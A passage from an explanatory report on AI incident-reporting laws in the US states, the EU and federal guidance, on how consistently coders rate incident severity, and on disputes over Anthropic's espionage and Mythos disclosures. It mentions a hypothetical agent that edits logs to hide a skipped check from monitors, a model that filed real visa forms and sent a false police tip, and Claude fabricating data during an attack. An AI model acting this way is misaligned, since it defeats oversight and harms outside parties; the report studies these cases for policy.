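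Only the fourth clause covers events in which nobody has come to harm, and it leaves the most room for judgement. For example, a coding agent inside an AI company might skip a required security check and then edit the logs so that its monitors won't notice. Because this is deception aimed at the developer's monitoring, outside a test built to provoke it, it is reportable if it shows a "materially increased" risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Nobody can measure the probability of such a catastrophe before or after the event, and the statute doesn't define how large an increase is material. An employee will therefore consider the event reportable if they think the edited logs reveal a general tendency to deceive, but not if they think the cause was a badly specified task.

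A developer has 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Both deadlines apply only to critical safety incidents, so an alarming event that falls outside the four clauses triggers neither.

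The report must include the reasons the incident qualifies. Developers have no equivalent form for incidents they considered and decided did not qualify, so the office has no regular way to check those decisions. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, and some near-threshold events may appear there. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a confidential portal through which members of the public can also report incidents. However, SB 53 requires the office to review developers' reports ("shall") and only permits it to review the public's ("may").

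The penalty for not reporting is up to $1 million per violation, depending on the violation's severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum for one violation is always less than 0.2 per cent of the company's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no civil penalty under the Act. The Act excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for a failure to report. The Attorney General would still first have to show that the event met the definition, which is harder when the clause is vague.

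Reporting too much does a company little harm by comparison. Reports are exempt from public records requests, and a developer can amend one when it learns more. The state's first annual summary, due from January 2027, will contain only anonymised and aggregated information.

### New York and Illinois

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered events such as a stolen model or a critical failure of safety controls even if nobody was hurt, as long as they gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's or veto the bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise that used much of California's text and kept some of New York's provisions.

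Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 and the amendment that carried out the deal on 27 March 2026. The amendment also narrowed the range of developers covered and delayed enforcement until 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*.

New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours and an earlier starting point. According to City & State New York (2025), a company must report if it reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, while California and Hochul's own proposal required a report only when one definitely had. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes the duty in the same way. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) instead reports that the 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident occurred, which would give a company that investigates slowly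 more time to report.

The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, Axios reported. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* confirms that the state's Attorney General enforces it. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which the developers fund through fees, can issue rules. Those rules could reduce the room for judgement by defining a phrase like "materially increased" before a dispute arises.

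Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed its law (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's four clauses almost word for word, along with the definition of catastrophic risk, so it has the same ambiguities. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Digital Policy Alert, *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*).

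Illinois differs from California mainly in its reporting deadline. A developer must report to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General within 72 hours of "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that a critical safety incident has occurred. If a developer finds suspicious logs on day 0, has enough evidence for a reasonable belief on day 2, and finishes its investigation on day 20, its Illinois report is due on day 5. In California, the company can argue that it "discovered" the incident only on day 20, which would make the report due on day 35. The Illinois wording also makes it harder to avoid the duty by leaving an investigation unfinished, because the duty depends on the facts the company has learned, whether or not it has drawn a conclusion from them.

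Illinois has the same 24-hour rule as California for imminent danger and the same penalties as New York, which again apply only to large developers. From 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. The audit covers the part of the Act on safety frameworks and transparency, but not the duty to report incidents, which is in a different part. However, each company must describe in its framework how it identifies critical safety incidents, and must follow that framework. An auditor could therefore reasonably ask to see how the company handled borderline cases. This would be more outside scrutiny than California provides for decisions that an incident was not critical.

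### The federal steps of October 2026

The United States has no federal statute that defines an AI incident and requires developers in general to report one. In October 2026, the Trump administration began demanding reports anyway. The events that prompted this demand would not have triggered any of the three state laws.

Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a government form, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed one visa application in May and 19 in August, all incomplete. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had hacked or compromised its systems. Police in Philadelphia also said they had received a false homicide tip from an Anthropic model.

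Nobody died or was injured in these events, so California's first and third clauses don't apply. The second doesn't apply either, since no catastrophe occurred. The fourth applies only if the model deceives its developer, and if the model deceived anyone here, it was the State Department and the police.

On 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force the president had announced five days earlier, responded with a public statement, printed in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The task force said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm, and that this was "not optional". The statement did not define "incident" or set a severity threshold, so taken literally it would cover every wrong answer a chatbot gives. It also did not specify how many hours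 or days "immediately" allowed. Anthropic had discovered the events in late September and told the State Department on 8 October, which would be too late for a 72-hour deadline but might just meet a 15-day one. The task force warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", but it did not say whether Anthropic's notification had been delayed.

It is also unclear what would happen to a company that judged wrongly. Curi and colleagues noted that the statement left penalties and enforcement open. The statement cited a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies but no statute. President Trump has called the memorandum "morally binding", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. A company that ignored the demand would probably have more to fear from the government's displeasure than from a court. However, several agencies whose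 heads lead the task force, such as the Federal Trade Commission, have their own legal powers.

The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and assigned Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The meeting also started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for working out the government's approach. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules, Stan reported, citing a White House account.

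On 16 October, the federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) published a more precise document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's term for advanced AI. The document defines an "SI control incident" as one in which one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise their operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures. The actions need not affect anyone outside the company. A near-miss falls short of this but presents "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of it.

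This definition is about control, while the EU and state definitions are mostly about harm, so the categories overlap only partly. The visa applications are probably an SI control incident, because nobody had told the model to use the real website. The nerve agent attack is not one, because the model followed its user's instructions. Even an agent that a hacker has hijacked with hidden commands falls outside the definition, because the agencies treat those commands as instructions.

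The words "significant" and "implicit" leave the developer a lot of discretion. It could classify twenty incomplete forms that nobody processed as a trivial error or as a significant breach of a government system's rules, and an implicit policy is by definition unwritten. The agencies acknowledge that control incidents vary in severity, but they list severity scores as an area for future work. Until those scores exist, they advise each company to set its own criteria and scoring, so under federal guidance the developer both creates the scale and applies it.

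Ignoring the practices carries no penalty, but state law could give federal guidance of this kind some legal force. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal guidance document whose standards for incident reporting are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standards instead, but it violates California law if it fails to meet them. Illinois has a similar provision, but the federal standard must also require independent audits.

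### The triggers compared

The table gives the position in early December 2026. The penalties are the maximum for failing to report.

| Category | Trigger | Deadline | Who decides first | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU serious incident, high-risk systems (Article 73; probably dormant until December 2027) | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible infrastructure disruption, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | Immediately once a causal link is reasonably likely, and within 2, 10 or 15 days of awareness | Provider | Set by each member state |
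| EU serious incident, general-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55; applies now) | The same outcomes, plus serious cybersecurity breaches for signatories of the Code | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days for signatories | Model provider | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California critical safety incident (applies now) | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Frontier developer | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
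| New York critical safety incident (enforced from January 2027) | Largely modelled on California's | 72 hours, from reasonable belief by most accounts | Developer | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois critical safety incident (from January 2027) | The same four clauses as California | 72 hours from facts that support a reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Frontier developer | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only |
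| Super Intelligence Force demand (since October 2026) | "Incidents", undefined | "Immediately" | Developer | None stated |
| SI control incident (voluntary) | Significant uninstructed actions by an AI agent that compromise its operator's controls | None that binds | Developer, using its own severity criteria | None |

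## How often do careful coders disagree?

Under most of these laws, the company that built the system decides first whether an incident is serious. If a critic disagrees, that doesn't necessarily mean either of them is bending the rating to suit an interest, because coders with no evident stake in the outcome disagree too. Several studies have measured how often such coders disagree, but most tested labels other than severity, such as the type of harm or its cause. In a small study that did test severity, two experts agreed only modestly more often than chance would predict.

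### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of incidents to which two coders give the same label. It is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. If serious incidents are rare, two coders who label every incident "not serious" without reading the reports will agree perfectly.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement one would expect if each coder had used the same labels in the same proportions but handed them out at random:

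κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Suppose two coders judge 100 incidents:

| | Coder B: serious | Coder B: not serious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: serious | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Coder A: not serious | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 90 incidents, so observed agreement is 0.90. Each coder calls 15 per cent of incidents serious. If they chose at random at that rate, both would say "serious" 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25 per cent of the time, and both would say "not serious" 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25 per cent of the time. Expected agreement is therefore 0.745, and kappa is 0.155 / 0.255, or about 0.61.

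MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) lists the names researchers often use for ranges of kappa: "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. A kappa of 0.61 therefore barely counts as substantial. Yet the two coders agreed on only 10 of the 20 incidents that at least one of them called serious. If "serious" triggered a report to a regulator, each coder would report 15 incidents, 5 of which the other would not.

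Kappa also depends on how common each label is. With the same ten split decisions, kappa rises to 0.80 if the coders agree on 45 serious and 45 non-serious incidents, and falls to 0.11 if they agree on one serious and 89 non-serious incidents. Raw agreement is 90 per cent in every case, so kappas from different sets of incidents are only roughly comparable.

Weighted kappa suits ordered scales because it treats a 2 against a 3 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 4. The usual version squares the gap between the ratings, so the second disagreement counts nine times as much as the first. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, but it can handle more than two coders and missing labels.

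### Tests of severity itself

In 2025, when the MIT tracker's software was new, Mylius spot-checked its ratings against those of a person who had read the same reports. In roughly 20 per cent of incidents, the software's severity rating seemed to be one or two levels away from the person's. In a few incidents the gap was much wider, sometimes because the reports lacked detail or were inconsistent. Disagreement was more common in qualitative categories than in quantitative ones.

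A one-level disagreement, between a 3 and a 4 out of five, could decide whether an incident gets an international response, because the escalation procedure that Gomez and colleagues tested has its threshold at level 4. The spot-checks were also informal, comparing a model with a person without correcting for chance. Mylius advised readers to treat trends in the tracker's data as illustrative until a proper study had checked them.

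MIT published a pilot study of coder agreement in June 2026. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read the raw reports on 10 incidents, following the same instructions as the model and using no outside knowledge. Each rated the severity of every incident in each of the tracker's ten original harm categories, which produced 100 pairs of ratings. The weighted kappa was 0.31, which counts as "fair" agreement. This means the squared gaps between the reviewers' ratings were about 69 per cent as large as would be expected if each reviewer's ratings were shuffled at random.

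Few incidents involve all ten types of harm, so both ratings in many of the 100 pairs were probably 1, for negligible or no harm. The reviewers could match on all of those and still disagree about much of the actual harm. Their agreement was higher, at 0.56, on which EU AI Act risk tier applied to each incident, but the tier is a regulatory category and doesn't measure how bad the harm was.

Ten incidents is a tiny sample, as MIT acknowledges. For the labels with one rating per incident, a single changed answer moves raw agreement by ten percentage points. The 100 severity ratings aren't 100 independent tests either, since a reviewer who misreads one report may get several of its ratings wrong. The true figure could easily be much higher or lower than 0.31.

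The reviewers discussed their differences and settled on consensus ratings, which MIT used to grade eight AI models. Several models matched or beat the human baseline on severity, so MIT's *incident timeline* describes the tracker's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to that between two human experts. For severity, that is a low standard. Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was among those that exceeded it by the most, yet it gave the same answer on repeated runs only 69 per cent of the time, averaged over all the labels in the study. The comparison also slightly favours the models, because MIT compared each model with ratings that two people had discussed and corrected, but compared each person with another person's first attempt.

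Four of the eight models initially did worse than chance on the EU risk tiers. After MIT clarified the instructions, Opus 4.6, a larger Anthropic model, reached the human baseline. Vague definitions had apparently caused some of the errors. But MIT developed and tested the new wording on the same 10 incidents, so we don't yet know how well it works on others.

### Disagreement about other labels

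Coders can disagree about whether an incident is of the relevant kind, even before they rate its severity. Mengesha and colleagues had people label samples of incidents for two questions, one about injuries and property damage involving self-driving cars and the other about chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. Three people worked on the first question and four on the second, without seeing the labels that an AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had given the same incidents. The table shows average kappas between pairs of coders.

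| Question | Label | Between humans | Between the model and humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | Right subject | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Self-driving cars | Right harm | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Self-driving cars | Both | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Chatbots | Right subject | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Chatbots | Right harm | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Chatbots | Both | 0.68 | 0.81 |

People agreed well on whether the harm in question had occurred, but less well on whether it involved the right kind of system or user. In the car cases, this may be because news stories don't always make clear whether a car was driving itself or only assisting its driver. The coders also labelled severity, but Mengesha and colleagues report no kappa for it. They describe the exercise as a sanity check, because there were only three to six pairs of humans per question and they ran a single model once. One human agreed perfectly with the model on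 the chatbot cases, so the researchers suspected that this person had somehow seen the model's labels.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger sample of 1,331 public incidents involving children. After a pilot round, two team members coded the incidents independently, and the team measured agreement on a random 150 before resolving any differences. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the main failure behind it. By Krippendorff's convention, values above 0.80 support firm conclusions and values between 0.67 and 0.80 support only tentative ones, so Jiao and colleagues treat their findings on failures as provisional.

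They did not test a severity scale. The closest measure was a yes-or-no flag for a plausible worst case, which coders could use when the reports did not confirm that harm had fully materialised. Its kappa was 0.58, the lowest of the three figures. That is a bad sign for any scale that counts near misses, because coders using one must also judge harm that may not have happened.

Even the category of harm can depend on a coding rule. At a high school in the Baltimore area, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues classify this as a loss of rights and freedoms, under autonomy, because nobody was physically hurt. A coder without that rule could reasonably have chosen psychological harm.

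The coders' backgrounds matter too. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2026) developed a taxonomy for attacks on AI systems in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, and three of them used it to tag five incidents. Because the tags were open-ended, they measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of tags that coders share divided by the number of different tags they use between them. If one coder chooses A, B and C and another chooses B, C and D, they share two of four tags, so the index is 0.5.

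The three coders' mean overlap was 0.71, with no correction for chance. All three had helped write the taxonomy, but they still disagreed, most of all in the fields on harm, where two of them had much less background than the third. These fields recorded the kind of harm rather than its severity, and Bieringer and colleagues leave severity scores for later work. ChatGPT's overlap with the human coders was lower, at around 0.55.

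Guidelines can reduce such differences, but CSET's experience suggests that they can't remove them. CSET has two annotators and a review for each incident, then checks the quality of a random selection again before publication. Using the form in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, annotators answer eight narrow questions, such as whether the event was a test under controlled conditions, before deciding whether one could expect harm in that setting. They can answer "maybe" when the evidence is unclear.

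Paeth and colleagues found that these questions reduced the variation between annotators but did not eliminate it, partly because people have different cultural and personal experiences. They give no figure for the remaining variation. That variation concerns the kind of harm and whether it happened, since CSET's second edition has no severity scale. The Annotator-1 page lists the questions but not the annotator's answers, so it doesn't show what the two people disagreed about before the review.

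### Perfect agreement on 20 incidents

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) reports a kappa of 1.00. Bajaj sorted 50 failures of AI products, 14 of them synthetic composites, into six classes, such as infrastructure failures and safety failures. A machine-learning engineer at Meta then classified 20 of the failures without seeing Bajaj's labels and matched them every time. Bajaj calls this strong evidence that experts can apply the classes consistently.

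Agreement on 20 incidents in a row is weak evidence that two coders rarely disagree. Coders who disagree on one incident in ten would still match on all 20 about 12 per cent of the time, since 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12. At the 95 per cent confidence level, the true disagreement rate could be as high as 14 per cent.

That alone would still leave a respectable kappa of about 0.8. The larger problem is that the coders were connected. Bajaj cites a paper the engineer had written on a closely related subject. Bajaj discloses this, but the two may well have thought about failures in similar terms before they started. The engineer also worked from incident descriptions rather than raw news reports, and at least one description seems to have included the cause. A simple keyword matcher, which Bajaj had developed on the same incidents, picked the "right" class for 49 of the 50, so the wording may have made many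 of the answers obvious. Jiao and colleagues tested a fairly similar label on 150 incidents and got 0.67.

Bajaj also gave every incident a severity level, from low to critical. The engineer received only the definitions of the six classes, so no second person rated severity.

AI coders can also be connected. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used two Claude models. Opus 5.5 coded 9,001 incidents, and Sonnet 5.5 independently coded a tenth of them. Over three runs, kappa between the models was 0.88 to 0.90 for the type of risk, but 0.66 to 0.84 for which organisation had deployed the system. The deployer can be hard to identify. In one case, AIID lists both Meta and the hackers who exploited a Meta system as the system's deployers.

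Anthropic makes both models, so they may share training data and blind spots, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated coders. The comparison with a human coder is more persuasive: on 100 incidents, Allmendinger and colleagues found a kappa of 0.92 between Opus and the human across all the labels, which did not include severity. But even high agreement shows only that the coders are consistent, not that they are accurate. If the only news story about an incident is wrong, every coder who reads it carefully will reach the same wrong answer.

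### What makes incidents hard to code

After reviewing more than 750 incidents, Paeth and colleagues concluded that some kinds of incident are hard to code even for a careful editor. Some, such as the Dutch benefits scandal, have no clear beginning or end. The harm to children in foster care continued after the accusations stopped. A coder who counts only the money the families lost will probably choose a lower severity level than one who also counts the years the children spent in care.

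Disinformation campaigns are even harder to code, because they may still be going on. The AI Incident Database (AIID) has a separate entry for a deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, because there was enough reporting on that one event. It covers other Russian operations in broad entries, because journalists had written about them as long-running campaigns. How reporters cover a story can therefore determine how much harm a coder has to rate at once. Sometimes an entry's date is also wrong. *Incident 8*, about Uber's self-driving cars running red lights in San Francisco, is dated August 2014, but the news reports attached to it describe events of December 2016.

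When similar harms recur, the rating depends on what the coder counts as one incident, as in the Dutch case. One AIID entry covers a federal investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. On CSET's first severity scale, a coder who rates the whole entry could choose "critical", for many deaths, while one who rates each crash separately would probably choose "severe" every time.

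AIID's editors have proposed grouping some repeated cases as "variants" of a known incident when they involve the same system, the same causes and similar harms. This keeps the list manageable when a chatbot with millions of users makes the same mistake thousands of times. But coders still have to decide whether a thousand small harms add up to a large one. A fixed counting rule would make them more consistent, even if it were rather arbitrary.

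Harm to society is harder to settle by rule. In 2020, YouTube's recommendation algorithm allegedly showed more content about election fraud to people who already doubted the election's legitimacy. Paeth and colleagues say it is unclear whether any individual viewer suffered direct harm. A coder who regards political polarisation as a harm in itself would see the case as serious, while one who needs an identifiable victim may see it as negligible. They disagree about what matters, so more facts about the algorithm might not resolve the disagreement.

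The facts are often missing as well. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains that AIID records public allegations and does not try to rule on every factual claim. According to the AI Incident Database, CSET's students marked 41 incidents as harm and 15 as near misses, and could not classify 44 as either.

New facts can also overturn a reasonable label. Uber at first blamed human error for a red-light violation in San Francisco, but in early 2017 journalists reported that the car had been driving itself. Two coders following the same instructions could have assigned blame differently if one had read the first stories and the other the later ones.

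Mandatory reporting would fill only some of these gaps. Paeth and colleagues point out that even a developer may not know how a customer had configured its system, and that the logs may be incomplete, corrupted or deliberately destroyed. They still think incident reporting is worthwhile, since aviation and cybersecurity learn from their incidents despite similar uncertainty.

Cause may be the hardest problem, because it depends on what would have happened if the AI system had behaved differently, which nobody can observe. Jiao and colleagues include the case of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. They code it as loss of life, with overreliance or misleading human-like design as the main failure. A coder who thinks the boy would probably have died anyway could accept every reported fact and still conclude that the chatbot caused little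 or none of the harm. If a scale rates only the harm the AI caused, one careful coder could put the case near the top and another near the bottom, and a clearer definition of "severe" would not resolve the disagreement.

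## Who gains from a higher or a lower rating?

When careful coders can place the same incident near the top or the bottom of a scale, people with a stake in the rating can pick the one that suits them. Almost every party has reasons to exaggerate severity in some cases and play it down in others. The reasons in the table are mostly inferences from each party's position, and many people in these groups will say what they believe.

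| Party | What a higher rating can bring | What a lower rating can bring |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | A model that looks powerful, a company that looks vigilant, and rules that smaller rivals struggle to meet | Fewer lawsuits, investigations and recalls |
| Safety campaigners | Attention, donations and support for regulation | Credibility after earlier false alarms, and good relations with developers |
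| Critics who think catastrophic risk is exaggerated | Proof that AI is unreliable, if the failure is an embarrassing one | Less support for strict rules, especially on open models |
| Critics who focus on present harms | Recognition for people whom AI has already hurt | Less attention to speculative dangers |
| Governments | A case for new powers and budgets | Protection for their own systems, officials and favoured industries |
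| Security vendors | Frightened customers | Customers who prefer the vendor's product to a rival's model |
| Claimants in court | Higher damages and more pressure to settle | A failure that looks ordinary, so the company should have foreseen it |
| The press | Readers for an alarming story | Readers for a debunking, and access to companies |
| Trackers | A database that looks important to funders and users | Fewer complaints and legal threats |

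Developers understandably fear liability. As Hoefer points out, a candid incident report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which helps plaintiffs and prosecutors as much as anyone trying to prevent a repeat. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* makes the industry's case for limiting what companies must report. The Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, wants precise definitions for mandatory reports and mostly voluntary channels for near misses. It argues that broad duties would bury officials in trivial reports and hide the serious ones. That argument is reasonable, but narrower duties would also leave the Forum's members with less to report.

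Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents with the US securities filings of the companies involved, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2 per cent of them. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67 per cent of system failures, but for only 2 per cent of harms to society, such as damage to democratic processes. Securities law requires companies to disclose only what matters to investors, so a company that isn't trying to hide anything could still leave out a harm that would never cost it money.

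But a developer can also gain from sounding alarmed. It may even ask for tougher rules, which outsiders can attribute to conscience or to strategy.

Government responses to Anthropic's disclosures of October 2026 reflected the agencies' own interests. The State Department stressed that the stray visa applications had not compromised its systems. The Philadelphia police complained that Anthropic took roughly two months to detect and report the false homicide tip, which its model had sent in July. Both may have been right, but the State Department was vouching for its own security, and the police were explaining why they had held a false tip for so long.

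In court, a claimant wants the harm to look serious but the failure behind it to look ordinary, because it is usually easier to blame a company for something it could have foreseen. The company may prefer to call the failure unprecedented. A critic who thinks catastrophic risk is exaggerated might emphasize a chatbot's stupid mistake and play down a case where a model gets around its developer's controls. The editors of incident trackers also have a stake because they need funding and readers, and MIT evaluated its own tracker in a pilot study.

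### The espionage report of November 2025

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers pretended to work for legitimate security firms and split the operation into tasks that looked innocent on their own. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, such as mapping networks, writing attack code and sorting stolen data. Humans chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic believed this was the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale".

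Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. He told a US senator who had reacted with alarm that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. Security researcher Daniel Card called the affair "a marketing stunt", according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

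LeCun's employer had released many of its own models openly, so it stood to lose from rules against open models. China had an even clearer reason to deny the attack. But the best criticism of Anthropic, that its report contained no indicators of compromise, didn't depend on anyone's motives. These indicators are traces, such as domain names and file fingerprints, that other organisations can search for in their own networks. Volexity, a security company, had published such details a month earlier about another group that it believed was using language models. Without indicators from Anthropic, outsiders had to take its word for the 80 to 90 per cent figure, because only Anthropic could see how the attackers had used Claude.

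Anthropic did publish some facts that weakened its story. It wrote that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data" and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, which it called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The day after the announcement, Anthropic also corrected its public summary, which had put the speed of the attack at thousands of requests per second. The true rate was often "multiple per second", so the error had exaggerated the speed by a factor of hundreds and made the attack sound more impressive.

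Much of this argument was about how much of the work Claude did, which most severity scales don't measure. The harm depends on what the attackers took from the few organisations they got into, and hardly at all on Claude's share of the work. That share matters more for causal confidence and for how many such attacks might follow. A coder could reasonably give the incident a middling rating for harm and still find it alarming as a precedent.

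Some sceptics had also argued that AI agents could not yet carry out multi-step attacks without human help. Five months later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, and found it could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks, Tom Quinn reported for the technology news site DIGIT. This doesn't confirm what an older model did in 2025, but it suggests that the sceptics' general argument soon became outdated.

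### Did Anthropic overstate what Mythos could do?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and decided it was too dangerous for general release. About 50 organisations got access through Project Glasswing so that they could fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. In the OECD's terms, the model was at most a hazard, so people were arguing about possible harm.

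Anthropic claimed "a leap" in Claude Mythos's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. OpenAI competes directly with Anthropic and also withheld a model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, from the general public because of its hacking ability. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of AI hype, wrote "I feel that we were played" in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. By contrast, *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy think tank IAPS, urged governments to treat Mythos as a "national security risk requiring urgent action".

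In *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the launch "very much a PR play by Anthropic" but also wrote that everyone who was panicking was "correct about the problem".

Press coverage was also divided. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* began with a disclosure that the columnist's fiancé worked at Anthropic. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* relied partly on a test by AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws.

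Fort writes in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap models in that test recovered much of Mythos's analysis of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But AISLE had given the models the relevant code and some hints. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a review by a former penetration tester, reports that all eight models spotted a fairly simple flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system, but only one fully identified a subtler flaw in a related system, OpenBSD. Semgrep, which sells code scanners, then gave several models the files containing the flaws and simply asked them to find vulnerabilities, and none identified either flaw.

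AISLE had an obvious reason to play Mythos down, and it later promoted its own product under the title *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*. The review also reports that Schneier, who had cited AISLE's test, is apparently an adviser to the company. These interests don't make the test results false, but the results don't show that a cheap model could have found the flaws without being told where to look.

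Anthropic's evidence also had gaps. Anthropic reported that security contractors had reviewed 198 of Mythos's findings and agreed with the model's severity ratings 89 per cent of the time, but it didn't disclose how often Mythos flagged sound code as faulty. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Lie (2026) complained that the public had seen only "a highlight reel". Such a selection can mislead even if every result in it is true.

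Mythos's results outside Anthropic were mixed. Daniel Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) reports that the model found one low-severity flaw in curl, the widely used data-transfer tool he maintains. Its other four reports about curl were false alarms. But curl is one of the most heavily checked programs, and other AI scanners had already been through it. Mozilla, which had far more code for Mythos to search, fixed 423 security flaws in its Firefox browser in April 2026, of which 271 were attributable to the model.

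Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) was the most thorough attempt to settle the matter, and it treated the two skills separately. For exploiting flaws, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Those intervals overlap, but some individual tests showed a much clearer gap. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos achieved the most serious kind of exploit on 16 to 18 flaws and GPT-5.5 on one or two.

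The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. New high-severity and critical flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations were 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also provided up to $100 million in credits for running the model, so a big increase in searching could explain much of the rise. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was very good at finding flaws, perhaps as good as an elite human researcher, but that earlier models were already good at it. The clearer improvements were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

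Anthropic was right about exploitation, but its claim about discovery went beyond the public evidence. Part of the disagreement had nothing to do with interests. Some people who saw little difference between Mythos and GPT-5.5 had seen results from an early version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others relied on tests where both models scored near the maximum, which can't show a difference even when there is one.

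### How much should a motive count?

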